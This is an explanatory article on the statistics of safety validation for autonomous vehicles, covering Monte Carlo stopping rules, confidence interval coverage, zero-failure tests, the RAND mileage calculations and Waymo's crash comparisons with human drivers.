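Some researchers do run ordinary simulation at this scale. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulated a car crossing a four-way intersection while a second car approached from one of the four roads. The first car measured the second car's position and speed through a sensor with random errors, and chose its acceleration after each of 23 measurements. A simulation counted as a failure if the distance between the cars reached zero.

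The researchers had trained a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples, to generate the sensor errors that lead to collisions. They needed a large sample of real failures for comparison, so they ran ordinary simulations on a dedicated computer cluster for three weeks. The first four columns of the table come from their results, and the last two from the formulas above.

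| Second car comes from | Simulations | Failures | Failures per million simulations | Relative half-width at 95 percent | Simulations needed for 0.3 at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 1.45 | 0.061 | 29.4 million |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 21.7 | 0.060 | 2.0 million |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 92.5 | 0.061 | 462,000 |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 757 | 0.045 | 56,000 |

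In the south scenario, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 failures. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1.36 to 1.54 failures per million, a relative half-width of about 6 percent. A relative half-width of 30 percent would have required 43 failures, or about 29 million simulations, one twenty-fourth of the run. Over all four scenarios, the total would fall from 771 million simulations to 32 million. If every simulation takes the same time, computing time would drop from three weeks to less than a day.

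The south, west and east scenarios each had slightly more than 1,000 failures, so their relative half-widths are almost the same, but the south scenario took 64 times as many simulations as the east one.

Whether the south scenario is worth that effort depends on what the tester wants to know. Suppose the second car is equally likely to come from any of the four roads, and the tester only wants the overall probability of a collision at this intersection. That probability is the average of the four, about 218 in a million. The north scenario contributes about 87 percent of it and the south only 0.2 percent. If the tester also drew the road at random, about 200,000 simulations would give a relative half-width of 0.3 at 95 percent confidence. Wang and colleagues needed failures of every kind, so they had good reason to simulate each road separately.

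The probabilities are a poor guide to real intersections, because Wang and colleagues chose the size of the sensor errors "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". A more accurate sensor would have made failures rarer and the run longer.

### Where 0.2 and 0.3 come from

These studies do not derive their thresholds from a safety requirement. Zhao and colleagues state the values of 0.2 and 80 percent without justifying them. Feng and colleagues call β a "predefined constant" in their 2019 paper, and in their 2021 and 2023 papers they describe 0.3 as a precision threshold set in advance. Huang and colleagues come closest to an explanation, saying that they wanted to compare the efficiency of two sampling models. The thresholds are conventions, and the researchers could reasonably have chosen others.

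The exact threshold β hardly matters when comparing methods. The formulas for the number of trials in crude Monte Carlo and importance sampling both contain the factor (z/β)², so the threshold and the confidence level, which sets z, cancel in their ratio. If a new method needs a thousandth of the trials at a threshold of 0.3, it also needs about a thousandth at 0.1. A paper that reports only this ratio therefore needs little justification for its threshold, as long as it applies the same one to both methods.

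The threshold matters much more when someone uses the estimate to make a decision about a vehicle. In the 2021 paper by Feng and colleagues, human drivers average 479,000 miles between accidents on highways. The first simulated vehicle averaged 513,000 miles, only 7 percent more. An estimate with a relative half-width of 0.3 cannot show that this vehicle is safer than a human driver, because the uncertainty is about four times the difference.

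A tester would need a relative half-width of about 0.07 to put the human rate outside a 95 percent interval around the vehicle's rate. That means about 760 collisions and 1.6 billion episodes, which would take roughly four weeks on the 500 processor cores the researchers used. The second vehicle averaged 1.54 million miles between accidents, more than three times the human figure, so a relative half-width of 0.3 is more precise than its comparison requires.

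## Can a simulation be stopped as soon as the relative half-width reaches the threshold?

In crude Monte Carlo, a tester can stop as soon as the relative half-width reaches the threshold and lose almost nothing, provided that the trials are independent and the threshold stays fixed during the run. The concern is that the tester calculates the relative half-width from the running estimate, so the stopping time depends on the data, and a run that looks precise by luck may end too soon.

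### Counting to 43

The relative half-width is undefined until the first collision, and a program that tries to calculate it before then normally keeps simulating. However, some programmers avoid the division by checking whether the half-width is at most 0.3 times the estimate. With no collisions, both quantities are zero, so the condition holds and the simulation stops after one trial with an estimate of zero.

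Wu and Kawai (2025), in *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods*, show a related failure by simulating a rule that stops when the half-width falls below a fixed 0.01, starting from the 30th trial. With p = 0.01, about 74 percent of runs have no event in the first 30 trials, so their half-width is zero and they stop with an estimate of zero. The runs averaged 147 trials, yet 99.8 percent of the estimates met the target, because zero is within 0.01 of the true value.

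With a threshold of 0.3 at 95 percent confidence, a run stops at the 43rd collision if the vehicle crashes less than about once in 60 trials. If it crashes more often, a small correction for n in the exact formula can let the run stop at the 42nd.

Statisticians call this method inverse binomial sampling, and J. B. S. Haldane discussed it in 1945. Trials continue until a preset number of collisions has occurred, so the number of trials is random rather than fixed in advance as in an ordinary test.

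The wait from one collision to the next averages 1/p trials. Huber (2022) points out in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables* that the standard deviation of this wait is almost as large. A single wait therefore gives a poor estimate of p. The total of 43 independent waits averages 43/p trials, with a standard deviation of about √43/p, or 15 percent of the average. If p is 1 in a million, the 43rd collision occurs after 31 million to 57 million trials in 95 percent of runs.

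The 15 percent is the same for every small p, so a tester who fixes the number of collisions knows the relative precision in advance without guessing p.

### The estimate is slightly too high

A run that stops at the 43rd collision always ends on a collision. If N is the number of trials at that point, the usual estimate, 43/N, is on average 43/42 times the true probability, or 2.4 percent too high. Leaving out the final trial removes the error. That trial had to be a collision, so the remaining N − 1 trials with their 42 collisions give the unbiased estimate

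estimated p = (k − 1)/(N − 1)

Suppose the 43rd collision happens in trial 40,000,000. The usual estimate is 1.075 in a million and the corrected one is 1.050 in a million.

The bias is small compared with the 15 percent standard error of a single run, but averaging many runs does not reduce it. The average of 100 such runs has a standard error of about 1.6 percent, so a bias of 2.4 percent would exceed it.

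Mendo (2009), in *Estimation of a Probability with Guaranteed Normalized Mean Absolute Error*, gives the average size of the corrected estimate's error as a share of p and proves that it stays below a fixed limit whatever the value of p. The limit is about 12.3 percent for 43 collisions and below 10 percent for 65.

Mendo also compares this with a test that fixes the right number of trials in advance, which would require knowing p. When p is tiny, stopping at the 43rd collision makes the average error only 1.2 percent larger than in a fixed test of the same average length. For example, an average error of 12.2 percent becomes about 12.3 percent.

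### Does the interval still have 95 percent coverage?

Much of the theory of such stopping rules applies only as the threshold approaches zero, and a threshold of 0.3 is far from that limit. Wu and Kawai describe a classic result by Chow and Robbins, who proved that the coverage approaches the stated confidence level as the permitted error shrinks to zero. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* objects to a similar rule by Nadas for relative precision because the number of trials is infinite in that limit.

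Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, measured coverage at realistic numbers of collisions. They set p to 1 in a million, simulated 100,000 experiments for each setting, and counted how many of the 95 percent intervals contained p. They tested both runs with a fixed number of trials and runs that stop at a preset number of collisions. The plain interval in the table is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson and exact intervals are alternatives described below.

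| Collisions (expected or preset) | Plain, fixed trials | Plain, preset collisions | Wilson, fixed trials | Wilson, preset collisions | Exact, fixed trials | Exact, preset collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.0% | 95.7% | 96.3% | 92.5% | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 95.5% | 96.3% | 93.7% | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| 30 | 93.1% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
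| 100 | 94.5% | 95.1% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 95.0% |

Stopping at a preset number of collisions improves the coverage of the plain interval. When that number is five, coverage is 95.7 percent, compared with 87.0 percent for a fixed number of trials that produces five collisions on average.

The reason is that a different quantity varies in each design. When p is tiny, the plain interval contains p exactly when n × p lies within 1.96√k of k. In a fixed test, k varies, and the interval uses √k in place of the true standard deviation, √(np). A count that is low by chance therefore makes both the estimate too low and the interval too narrow. For example, if the expected count is five and the tester sees one collision, the interval extends only to the equivalent of 2.96 collisions and misses the true value. When k is preset, n × p varies instead, with mean k and standard deviation √k. The tester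 knows k in advance, so the interval uses the true standard deviation rather than an estimate.

Bai and Lam also warn against a circular argument in fixed tests. A tester who sees 30 collisions may infer that about 30 were expected and that the normal approximation is therefore safe, but the first inference already relies on a similar approximation. The tester avoids this problem by choosing the number 30 before the run.

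For a run that ends at the 43rd collision, direct calculation gives the plain interval a coverage of 95.1 percent. The true p lies above the interval in about 3.3 percent of runs and below it in about 1.6 percent, so a wrong interval is about twice as likely to make the vehicle look too safe as too dangerous.

The exact interval corrects this imbalance. It contains every value of p for which the observed result would not be too unlikely, allowing a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side. For a run that stops at the 43rd collision, it extends from about 28 percent below 43/N to 32 percent above it. If the 43rd collision happens in trial 40,000,000, the plain interval is 0.75 to 1.40 in a million and the exact one is 0.78 to 1.42 in a million.

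If the tester had instead fixed the number of trials and counted 43 collisions, the exact interval would extend from 28 percent below the estimate to 35 percent above it. The upper limit is higher because the last trial is not certain to be a collision. Each interval is correct for its own kind of test, so a report has to state how the run ended.

### Thirty percent of the estimate or of the true value

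With a relative half-width of 0.3, the estimate can differ from p by more than 30 percent of p even when the interval contains p. If the estimate is 43 percent above p, then p is 30 percent below the estimate and still inside the interval. Wu and Kawai note that an error of at most β relative to the estimate can be as large as β/(1 − β) relative to the true value.

With 43 collisions, the usual estimate, 43/N, is off by more than 30 percent of p in about 6.1 percent of runs, and nearly all of those estimates are too high. The corrected estimate, 42/(N − 1), is off by that much in just over 5.0 percent of runs, so a tester who wants 95 percent confidence misses that goal by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

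### When the number of trials is fixed

The choice of interval matters more when the tester has a fixed computing budget or analyses a test that someone else has already finished. In *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, McGrath and Burke (2023) compare four intervals for probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in a million. They judge the intervals by coverage and relative half-width, which they call the relative margin of error.

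The plain interval is usually called the Wald interval. The Wilson interval contains every p within 1.96 standard errors of the estimate, with the standard error calculated from p instead of from the estimate. The Agresti-Coull interval is the Wald interval calculated after adding about two collisions and four trials to the data. The Clopper-Pearson interval is the exact interval for a fixed number of trials.

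McGrath and Burke chose a relative margin, calculated the number of trials with the formula that Zhao and colleagues use, and then computed the coverage of the Wald interval. For every p from 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million, coverage is 95.0 percent with a margin of 0.2, 94.7 percent with 0.3, 93.3 percent with 0.5 and 90.4 percent with 0.75. At p = 1 in a million, margins of 0.5 and 0.75 need only 15 million and 6.8 million trials.

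Adding trials can lower the coverage. At p = 1 in a million, the Wald interval has 93.6 percent coverage with 7.5 million trials, 89.2 percent with 8 million and 94.0 percent with 9 million. The number of collisions is a whole number, so a small change in n can make the interval for one more possible count miss p. A tester can't rely on the coverage at a single n, so McGrath and Burke also looked for the number of trials beyond which the coverage stays within a tolerance.

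The second column of the next table shows each formula's result for 43 collisions. The other two columns show the results for p = 1 in a million.

| Interval | Range for 43 collisions, relative to the estimate | Trials until coverage stays within 2 points of 95%, margin at most 0.75 | Trials until coverage stays within 1 point of 95%, margin at most 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | −30% to +30% | 28 million | 74 million |
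| Wilson | −26% to +35% | 7.5 million | 29 million |
| Agresti-Coull | −26% to +35% | 12 million | 47 million |
| Clopper-Pearson | −28% to +35% | 17 million | 100 million |

The Wilson interval needs the fewest trials under both tolerances. The Clopper-Pearson figure of 100 million trials is misleading for safety work, because McGrath and Burke also count coverage above 96 percent as a failure. The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never falls below the stated confidence level, and it takes many trials for the excess to shrink to one percentage point.

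"Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events" recommends a relative margin between 0.1 and 0.5 and calls an interval with a margin above 1 unacceptable. Below 0.1, the number of trials becomes excessive for most purposes. The four intervals it compares perform similarly within the recommended range, which includes the usual thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, so a poor choice of interval does limited harm. At the usual rule's 43 million trials or more, the Wald interval's coverage stays within two percentage points of 95 percent.

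Bai and Lam reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They recommend the exact interval when the tester must guarantee the confidence level, and the Wilson interval otherwise.

### Rules with a proven guarantee

A simulated coverage of 95.1 percent at p = 1 in a million is good evidence, but it does not prove the coverage for every p. Several stopping rules are proven to guarantee that, for every p, the chance of a relative error larger than ε is at most δ. An error of 30 percent with 95 percent confidence corresponds to ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05.

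The simplest proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which needs a bound on the variance of the estimate. For inverse binomial sampling, Mendo cites the result that the corrected estimate has an average squared error less than p²/(k − 2), where p is the collision probability and k is the number of collisions at which the simulation stops. The chance of a relative error above 30 percent is then less than 1/(0.09(k − 2)), so 225 collisions are enough to keep it below 5 percent.

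Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross found a rule that needs fewer collisions. A run stops when the sum of the scores reaches

1 + (1 + ε) × 4(e − 2) × ln(2/δ)/ε²

where e is 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.05 this comes to 154.09, so the run needs 155 collisions. Huber (2013), in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*, and *Outward Influence and Cascade Size Estimation in Billion-scale Networks* (2017) state the rule with the same constant. It applies to any score between 0 and 1, so it also covers a test that scores each crash by its probability of injury.

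Because the rule is so general, it requires more collisions than necessary when the scores are only zeros and ones. At 155 collisions, the estimate is wrong by more than 30 percent in about one run in 1,000, although the rule allows one in 20. Huber calls the factor 4(e − 2), about 2.87, an artefact of the analysis and argues that the correct factor is probably 2.

*Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a similar rule, which stops the simulation when the number of collisions exceeds (1 + ε)ln(2/δ) / [(1 + ε)ln(1 + ε) − ε]. For the same error and confidence level, this is 117 collisions.

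Huber avoids the loose bounds with the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme. For each trial, the computer draws a random waiting time from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. R is the sum of these times through the k-th collision, and the estimate is (k − 1)/R.

The added randomness makes the proof exact. When the waits between events follow an exponential distribution, the total time until the k-th event follows a gamma distribution. Here collisions occur at a rate of exactly p per unit of waiting time, so p affects only the scale of R. The relative error of the estimate therefore has the same distribution for every p, and the tester can calculate the exact chance that it exceeds 30 percent. The smallest k that keeps this chance at or below 5 percent is 44.

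The random times are useful for the proof, but they hardly change the estimate when p is small. Over 43 million trials, their total typically differs from 43 million by about 6,600, or 0.015 percent. Instead of drawing each time separately, the computer can draw their total once from the gamma distribution at the end.

In *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, Huber describes the scheme as the method that had previously needed the fewest samples on average. The paper's newer method is faster only when p is not close to zero, so it is of little use for rare collisions.

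*Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo and Hernando, 2008) derives the highest confidence level that any estimate can guarantee for all p when a run stops at a preset number of collisions. It also gives an estimate that reaches this level under mild conditions. These conditions hold for an error of 30 percent at 95 percent confidence, where 41 is the smallest number of collisions that can provide the guarantee.

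To stop three collisions earlier, at 41, the tester has to report about 38.5/(N + 1). Estimates from such runs tend to stray further above p than below it, so a lower estimate lands inside the 30 percent range more often. But it is almost 4 percent too low on average, which makes the vehicle look slightly safer than it is. In a safety test, saving three collisions is not worth that bias.

With ten collisions, Mendo and Hernando can guarantee at 95 percent confidence that the estimate is within a factor of 1.88 of the true probability. That may be enough for a first look at a new version of the software.

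The next table compares how long each rule takes to reach an error of 30 percent at 95 percent confidence, again assuming 600 trials a second.

| Rule | Collisions | Guarantee for every p | Average time if p is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal inverse binomial estimate | 41 | yes | 19 hours |
| Relative half-width of 0.3 | 43 | no | 20 hours |
| Gamma Bernoulli scheme | 44 | yes | 20 hours |
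| Rule from *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* | 117 | yes | 2.3 days |
| Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross | 155 | yes | 3.0 days |
| Chebyshev's inequality | 225 | yes | 4.3 days |

A guarantee requires one extra collision if the tester uses the gamma distribution, but 3.6 times as many trials under the rule of Dagum et al., because the proof of that rule is loose. For an error of 10 percent and p = 1 in 100, Huber calculates that the Gamma Bernoulli scheme needs an average of 38,500 trials and the Dagum rule 116,700. Someone who knew p in advance would need 37,550.

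### When stopping early does cost coverage

These good results depend on the scores being independent zeros and ones. Wu and Kawai tested many stopping rules by simulation and found that early stopping can severely reduce coverage in other settings.

One test applied the usual rule to a lognormal distribution, in which rare, very large values account for much of the mean. The target was an error of at most 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. In the more extreme of the two reported cases, coverage was only 83 to 85 percent, and raising the minimum number of trials from 20 to 1,000 barely helped. A run that has not yet produced one of the large values has a low mean and a low standard deviation, so it looks precise and stops too soon. The weighted results of importance sampling can have the same shape, but those of crude Monte Carlo cannot, because every crash scores 1.

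Dependence between trials lowers coverage more. Wu and Kawai also simulated series in which each value carries over a fraction of the previous one, and stopped them as if the values were independent. Coverage fell to 86.5 percent with a fraction of 0.3, 59.6 percent with 0.7, and 24.8 percent with 0.95. A tester who cuts one long drive into 400-metre pieces and treats them as independent trials risks the same kind of error.

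Stopping when the running estimate seems to have settled is also unreliable. In a test with exponentially distributed values, a rule of this kind stopped after 129 samples on average and met its target in only 74.3 percent of runs. It would do worse for rare collisions. After one collision in a million trials, another trial without a collision changes the estimate by one part in a million, so the estimate looks stable even though it is based on a single collision.

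Inverse binomial sampling, which stops a simulation after a fixed number of events, needs nearly 400 events to estimate a probability to within 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. Wu and Kawai tested it against this target but stopped after 50 or 100 events. At p = 0.001, only 51.4 and 67.7 percent of the estimates, respectively, met the target. These low rates are due to the small number of events, not a fault in the method. With 100 events, the standard error is about 10 percent, and an estimate lies within one standard error of the truth about 68 percent of the time.

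Their results for the Gamma Bernoulli scheme also need a correction. At p = 0.01 it reached 94.9 percent coverage with 38,900 trials, as the theory predicts. At p = 0.001 their table gives 68.3 percent coverage and 9,997 trials, and they conclude that the scheme deteriorates for rare events. Both figures are identical to those for inverse binomial sampling with 100 events at p = 0.01, so they were probably copied by mistake. A run of 9,997 trials at p = 0.001 has only about ten events, and the scheme would not stop before roughly 389 events. Huber also proved that the scheme has the same coverage for every p.

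In the same test, a more elaborate algorithm, also by Dagum and his co-authors, met the target in every run, but it needed an average of 660,166 trials at p = 0.01, about 17 times as many as the Gamma Bernoulli scheme. The algorithm was only required to meet the target in 95 percent of runs, so most of those trials were unnecessary.

### A workable procedure

Before the run, the tester chooses the permitted error, the confidence level, the number of collisions and a maximum number of trials. For an error of 30 percent at 95 percent confidence, 44 collisions are a sensible choice. This is one more than the relative half-width requires, and it is enough for the Gamma Bernoulli guarantee. If p is 1 in a million, the extra collision takes about 28 minutes at 600 trials a second. For an error of 10 percent, Huber calculates 388 collisions, against 384 from the usual formula.

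The tester should also number the trials in advance and count collisions in that order. On a cluster of processors, a trial that ends in a collision may finish sooner than one that runs its full length, so counting results as they arrive slightly favours collisions. The effect is negligible when 500 processors run tens of millions of short trials. It matters more when each trial takes several minutes and the test has only a few thousand trials.

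When the 44th collision occurs, on trial N, the tester reports 43/(N − 1) as the estimate, together with the exact interval for a preset number of collisions. If N is 41,000,000, the estimate is 1.05 in a million and the 95 percent interval is 0.78 to 1.41 in a million.

A maximum number of trials limits the length of the run if the vehicle is much safer than expected. If the limit is 100 million trials and the run reaches it with only ten collisions, the tester reports k/n, or 0.1 collisions per million trials, with the Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.048 to 0.184 per million. That interval is wide, but its coverage is still at least 95 percent. Stopping other runs early at 44 collisions does not change the probability of a count of ten or fewer, because those runs would also have had at least 44 collisions at the limit.

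The tester should not extend the run just because the result is inconvenient. Suppose the vehicle's true collision probability equals the human rate, and the tester declares a difference if the 95 percent interval excludes that rate after 43 collisions. If the interval includes the rate, the tester continues to 86 collisions and checks again. The second check raises the chance of declaring a false difference from 5 percent to about 8 percent, and every further check raises it more.

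## Is it cheaper to show that a vehicle is safe enough than to measure its collision rate?

Showing that a vehicle is safe enough usually takes far fewer trials than measuring its collision probability if the vehicle is several times safer than required. If it is only slightly safer than required, showing that it is safe enough can take more trials than measuring the probability.

The procedure above uses 44 collisions to estimate p. A regulator may only want to know whether p is below a fixed limit, and a passenger may only care whether it is lower than the rate for human drivers. Neither question requires a precise estimate. The tester needs just enough data to rule out values of p at or above the threshold.

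### Three million trials without a collision

Suppose the limit, L, is 1 collision in a million trials, and a tester runs n trials without seeing any. If p were exactly at the limit, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − L) to the power of n, and for a more dangerous vehicle it would be smaller still. The tester chooses n so that this chance is 5 percent:

(1 − L)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − L) ≈ 3/L

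The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − L) is almost exactly −L when L is tiny. Three million trials without a collision therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that p is below 1 in a million. At 600 trials a second, these trials take 83 minutes. Measuring a probability of 1 in a million to a relative half-width of 0.3 takes 43 million trials, or about 20 hours at the same speed.

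This test needs fewer trials, but it often fails vehicles that are safer than the limit. A vehicle with collision probability p gets through 3/L trials without a collision with probability 0.05^(p/L). At the limit, that is 5 percent, as intended. A vehicle at half the limit passes only 22 percent of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, a vehicle needs a collision probability about 1/28 of the limit.

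Testers can make the test fairer by allowing a few collisions and running more trials. For each number of allowed collisions, the table gives the number of trials that keeps the pass rate at 5 percent for a vehicle exactly at the limit.

| Collisions allowed | Trials if the limit is 1 in a million | Chance of passing at the limit | At half the limit | At a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
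| 0 | 3.0 million | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 5% | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 5% | 77% | over 99.9% |

Even the last row requires a fifth of the 85 million trials needed to measure a collision rate of half the limit with a relative half-width of 0.3.

Here too, the tester has to choose the row before the run. A tester who plans for zero collisions but extends the run to 4.7 million trials after seeing one will pass a vehicle exactly at the limit 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

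### The RAND calculations

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated vehicles would have to drive on real roads to answer each of the three questions. Their benchmarks were the 2013 US rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. All their results in the table use 95 percent confidence.

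| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate at most the benchmark, if the vehicles have no failures? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| What is the rate, to within 20 percent, if it equals the benchmark? | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| Is the rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 percent lower? | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

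The first row applies the zero-failure test, treating each mile as a trial. Dividing 3.0 by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives 275 million miles. The second row applies the relative half-width formula with a threshold of 0.2, which requires 96 deaths. This row is based on deaths rather than fatal crashes, so the true distance would be somewhat longer.

Other papers sometimes give the third answer as 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Both figures come from the RAND report, but they correspond to different chances of success. Kalra and Paddock first calculated the distance at which a vehicle 20 percent safer than human drivers would, on average, land exactly on the pass mark. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the automated vehicles about 43, which is also the most that still passes. Because the count varies by chance, a fleet that really is 20 percent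 safer would fail about half of such tests. Raising the chance of success, called power, to 80 percent takes 11.3 billion miles. The report's summary table gives this figure, and it is the better one to quote.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot demonstrate safety by test driving alone. They calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion.

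The assumed number of cars is easy to criticize. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This objection doesn't change the number of miles required, but the conclusion that nobody could drive them is weaker than it was in 2016. By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, about the distance in the first calculation.

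### The safer the vehicle, the shorter the comparison

A vehicle's margin over human drivers has a much larger effect on the cost of a comparison than the choice of fleet. Let A be the fraction by which the vehicle's crash rate is lower than the human rate. Rearranging the RAND formula gives the length of the test as the number of crashes that human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance:

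expected human crashes = 6.2 × (1 − A)/A²

The factor 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence and 0.842 to 80 percent power. If A is small, halving it makes the test about four times as long. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the test would take 215 billion miles for a vehicle 5 percent safer than human drivers.

The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is poor for small counts. The next table compares the formula's results with those calculated from exact Poisson probabilities, which describe counts of rare independent events. The last column converts the exact results to miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

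| True improvement over human drivers | Expected human crashes, RAND formula | Expected human crashes, exact | Crashes allowed for the vehicle | Miles for deaths, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 124 | 141 | 121 | 12.9 billion |
| 50 percent | 12 | 19 | 12 | 1.8 billion |
| 90 percent | 0.8 | 4.7 | 1 | 435 million |

For a vehicle 90 percent safer, the approximate formula gives a test distance of 70 million miles, in which only 0.8 human crashes are expected. That distance can't be enough, because the zero-failure test requires 3.0 expected human crashes even when the vehicle has none. Kalra and Paddock advise using exact intervals when a test produces fewer than 30 failures.

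Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected to RAND, Mobileye and Volvo using the normal curve this way. Using exact methods for zero to ten fatal crashes, Young found that validating a fleet in the United States, California or China takes millions of miles rather than billions. Validation in Sweden takes 1.9 billion miles because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

Exact counting explains little of that difference. In the table, it lengthens the test for a vehicle 20 percent safer than human drivers, from about 11 billion miles to 13 billion. Young's distances are short mainly because they assume that the fleet has at most ten fatal crashes, which is realistic only if the vehicles are far safer than human drivers.

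Young also uses a slightly lenient method, called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. If the fleet has no fatal crashes and the human rate is accurately known, the fleet must drive far enough that human drivers would be expected to have 2.3 fatal crashes, rather than 3.0. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass 10 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

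In 2021, Feng and colleagues needed 3.2 times as many episodes to measure the accident rate of the safer of their two simulated vehicles as they did for the other. Showing that a vehicle beats their human benchmark takes fewer episodes for the safer one, because its margin is larger, with an accident rate less than a third of the human rate. A test that allows four accidents in 17.6 million episodes has an 84 percent chance of showing that the safer vehicle beats the benchmark, while measuring its accident rate took 141 million episodes.

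The other vehicle is only slightly safer than human drivers. Showing this with 80 percent power would take about 2.7 billion episodes, 60 times as many as measuring its accident rate took. A test with the 1.6 billion episodes calculated earlier would succeed only about half the time.

Some policies allow a test that takes fewer miles. Kalra and Paddock mention a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a vehicle is at most slightly worse than a human driver. If a regulator tolerates a death rate 20 percent above the human one, and the vehicle's true rate is 20 percent below it, the test needs under 4 billion miles instead of 13 billion. However, a vehicle that passes may still be slightly more dangerous than a human driver.

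### Which human rate to use

The calculations above treat the human rate as a known number, but small changes in its definition can change it substantially. A fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, whereas national statistics usually count a collision between two cars once. According to Waymo's safety page, police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so human drivers had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing an automated vehicle's rate with the first number makes the vehicle look almost twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

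For the simulated highway vehicle of Feng and colleagues, a limit of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles equals 0.82 per million episodes of 400 metres. A test of that limit that allows three collisions takes 9.5 million episodes, or 4.4 hours at 600 trials a second. The vehicle's collision probability is 1.58 in 10 million, so it would pass about 94 percent of the time. Measuring that probability to within 30 percent at 95 percent confidence takes 270 million episodes, or more than five days. Because the limit covers all roads, passing would not show that the vehicle is safer than a human driver on that highway.

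Kalra and Paddock give two more reasons to distrust a fixed human benchmark. Estimates of how many crashes the police miss conflict, and human driving changes. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a vehicle that beats today's drivers may not beat those of ten years from now. Kalra and Paddock argue that testers should treat the human rate as uncertain and compare an estimate of it with an estimate of the vehicle's rate, which takes more miles.

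The random part of that uncertainty hardly matters in practice. Waymo tested this with an earlier set of its data, which contained 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, 71 percent fewer than the benchmark. The difference would have been significant even if the human rate had come from only 10 million miles of driving, and beyond 100 million miles of human driving the interval barely changed. Errors in what the police record are the larger concern because they do not shrink as human mileage grows.

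### What a driverless fleet has shown

Waymo's comparison with human drivers, which runs through June 2026, is the largest published. For each type of crash, Waymo reports how many fewer it had than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table are calculated from those differences. The relative half-width is for 95 percent confidence. The last column divides the upper end of the exact interval for Waymo's count by the expected human count.

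| Severity | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Relative half-width | Waymo's upper limit as a share of the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 1.13 | 15 percent |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 13 | 286 | 0.54 | 8 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.22 | 23 percent |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.14 | 21 percent |

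The first row shows most clearly why the three questions need different amounts of data. Three crashes are far too few to measure a rate. The exact interval runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and McGrath and Burke would call a relative half-width above 1 unacceptable. Yet the comparison with human drivers is statistically clear, because even 8.8 crashes is far below 58.

Waymo's statisticians have met the same problem. According to *Behavioral Event Detection and Rate Estimation for Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (2023), the event types that matter most to the company typically occur fewer than five to ten times, so the usual approximations can fail. The paper presents a more cautious interval that also accounts for cases where human reviewers have checked only some of the events flagged by software.

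Results for single cities show the zero-failure test at work. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and its page reports a 100 percent reduction for each of them. However, the evidence differs greatly:

| City | Miles | Expected serious crashes for human drivers | Chance that drivers at the human rate would have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.004 percent |
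| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3 percent |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15 percent |

Los Angeles easily exceeds the 3.0 expected crashes that the test requires, and Austin passes narrowly. In Atlanta, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no such crashes about one time in seven, so the 100 percent figure is only weak evidence so far that the fleet is safer.

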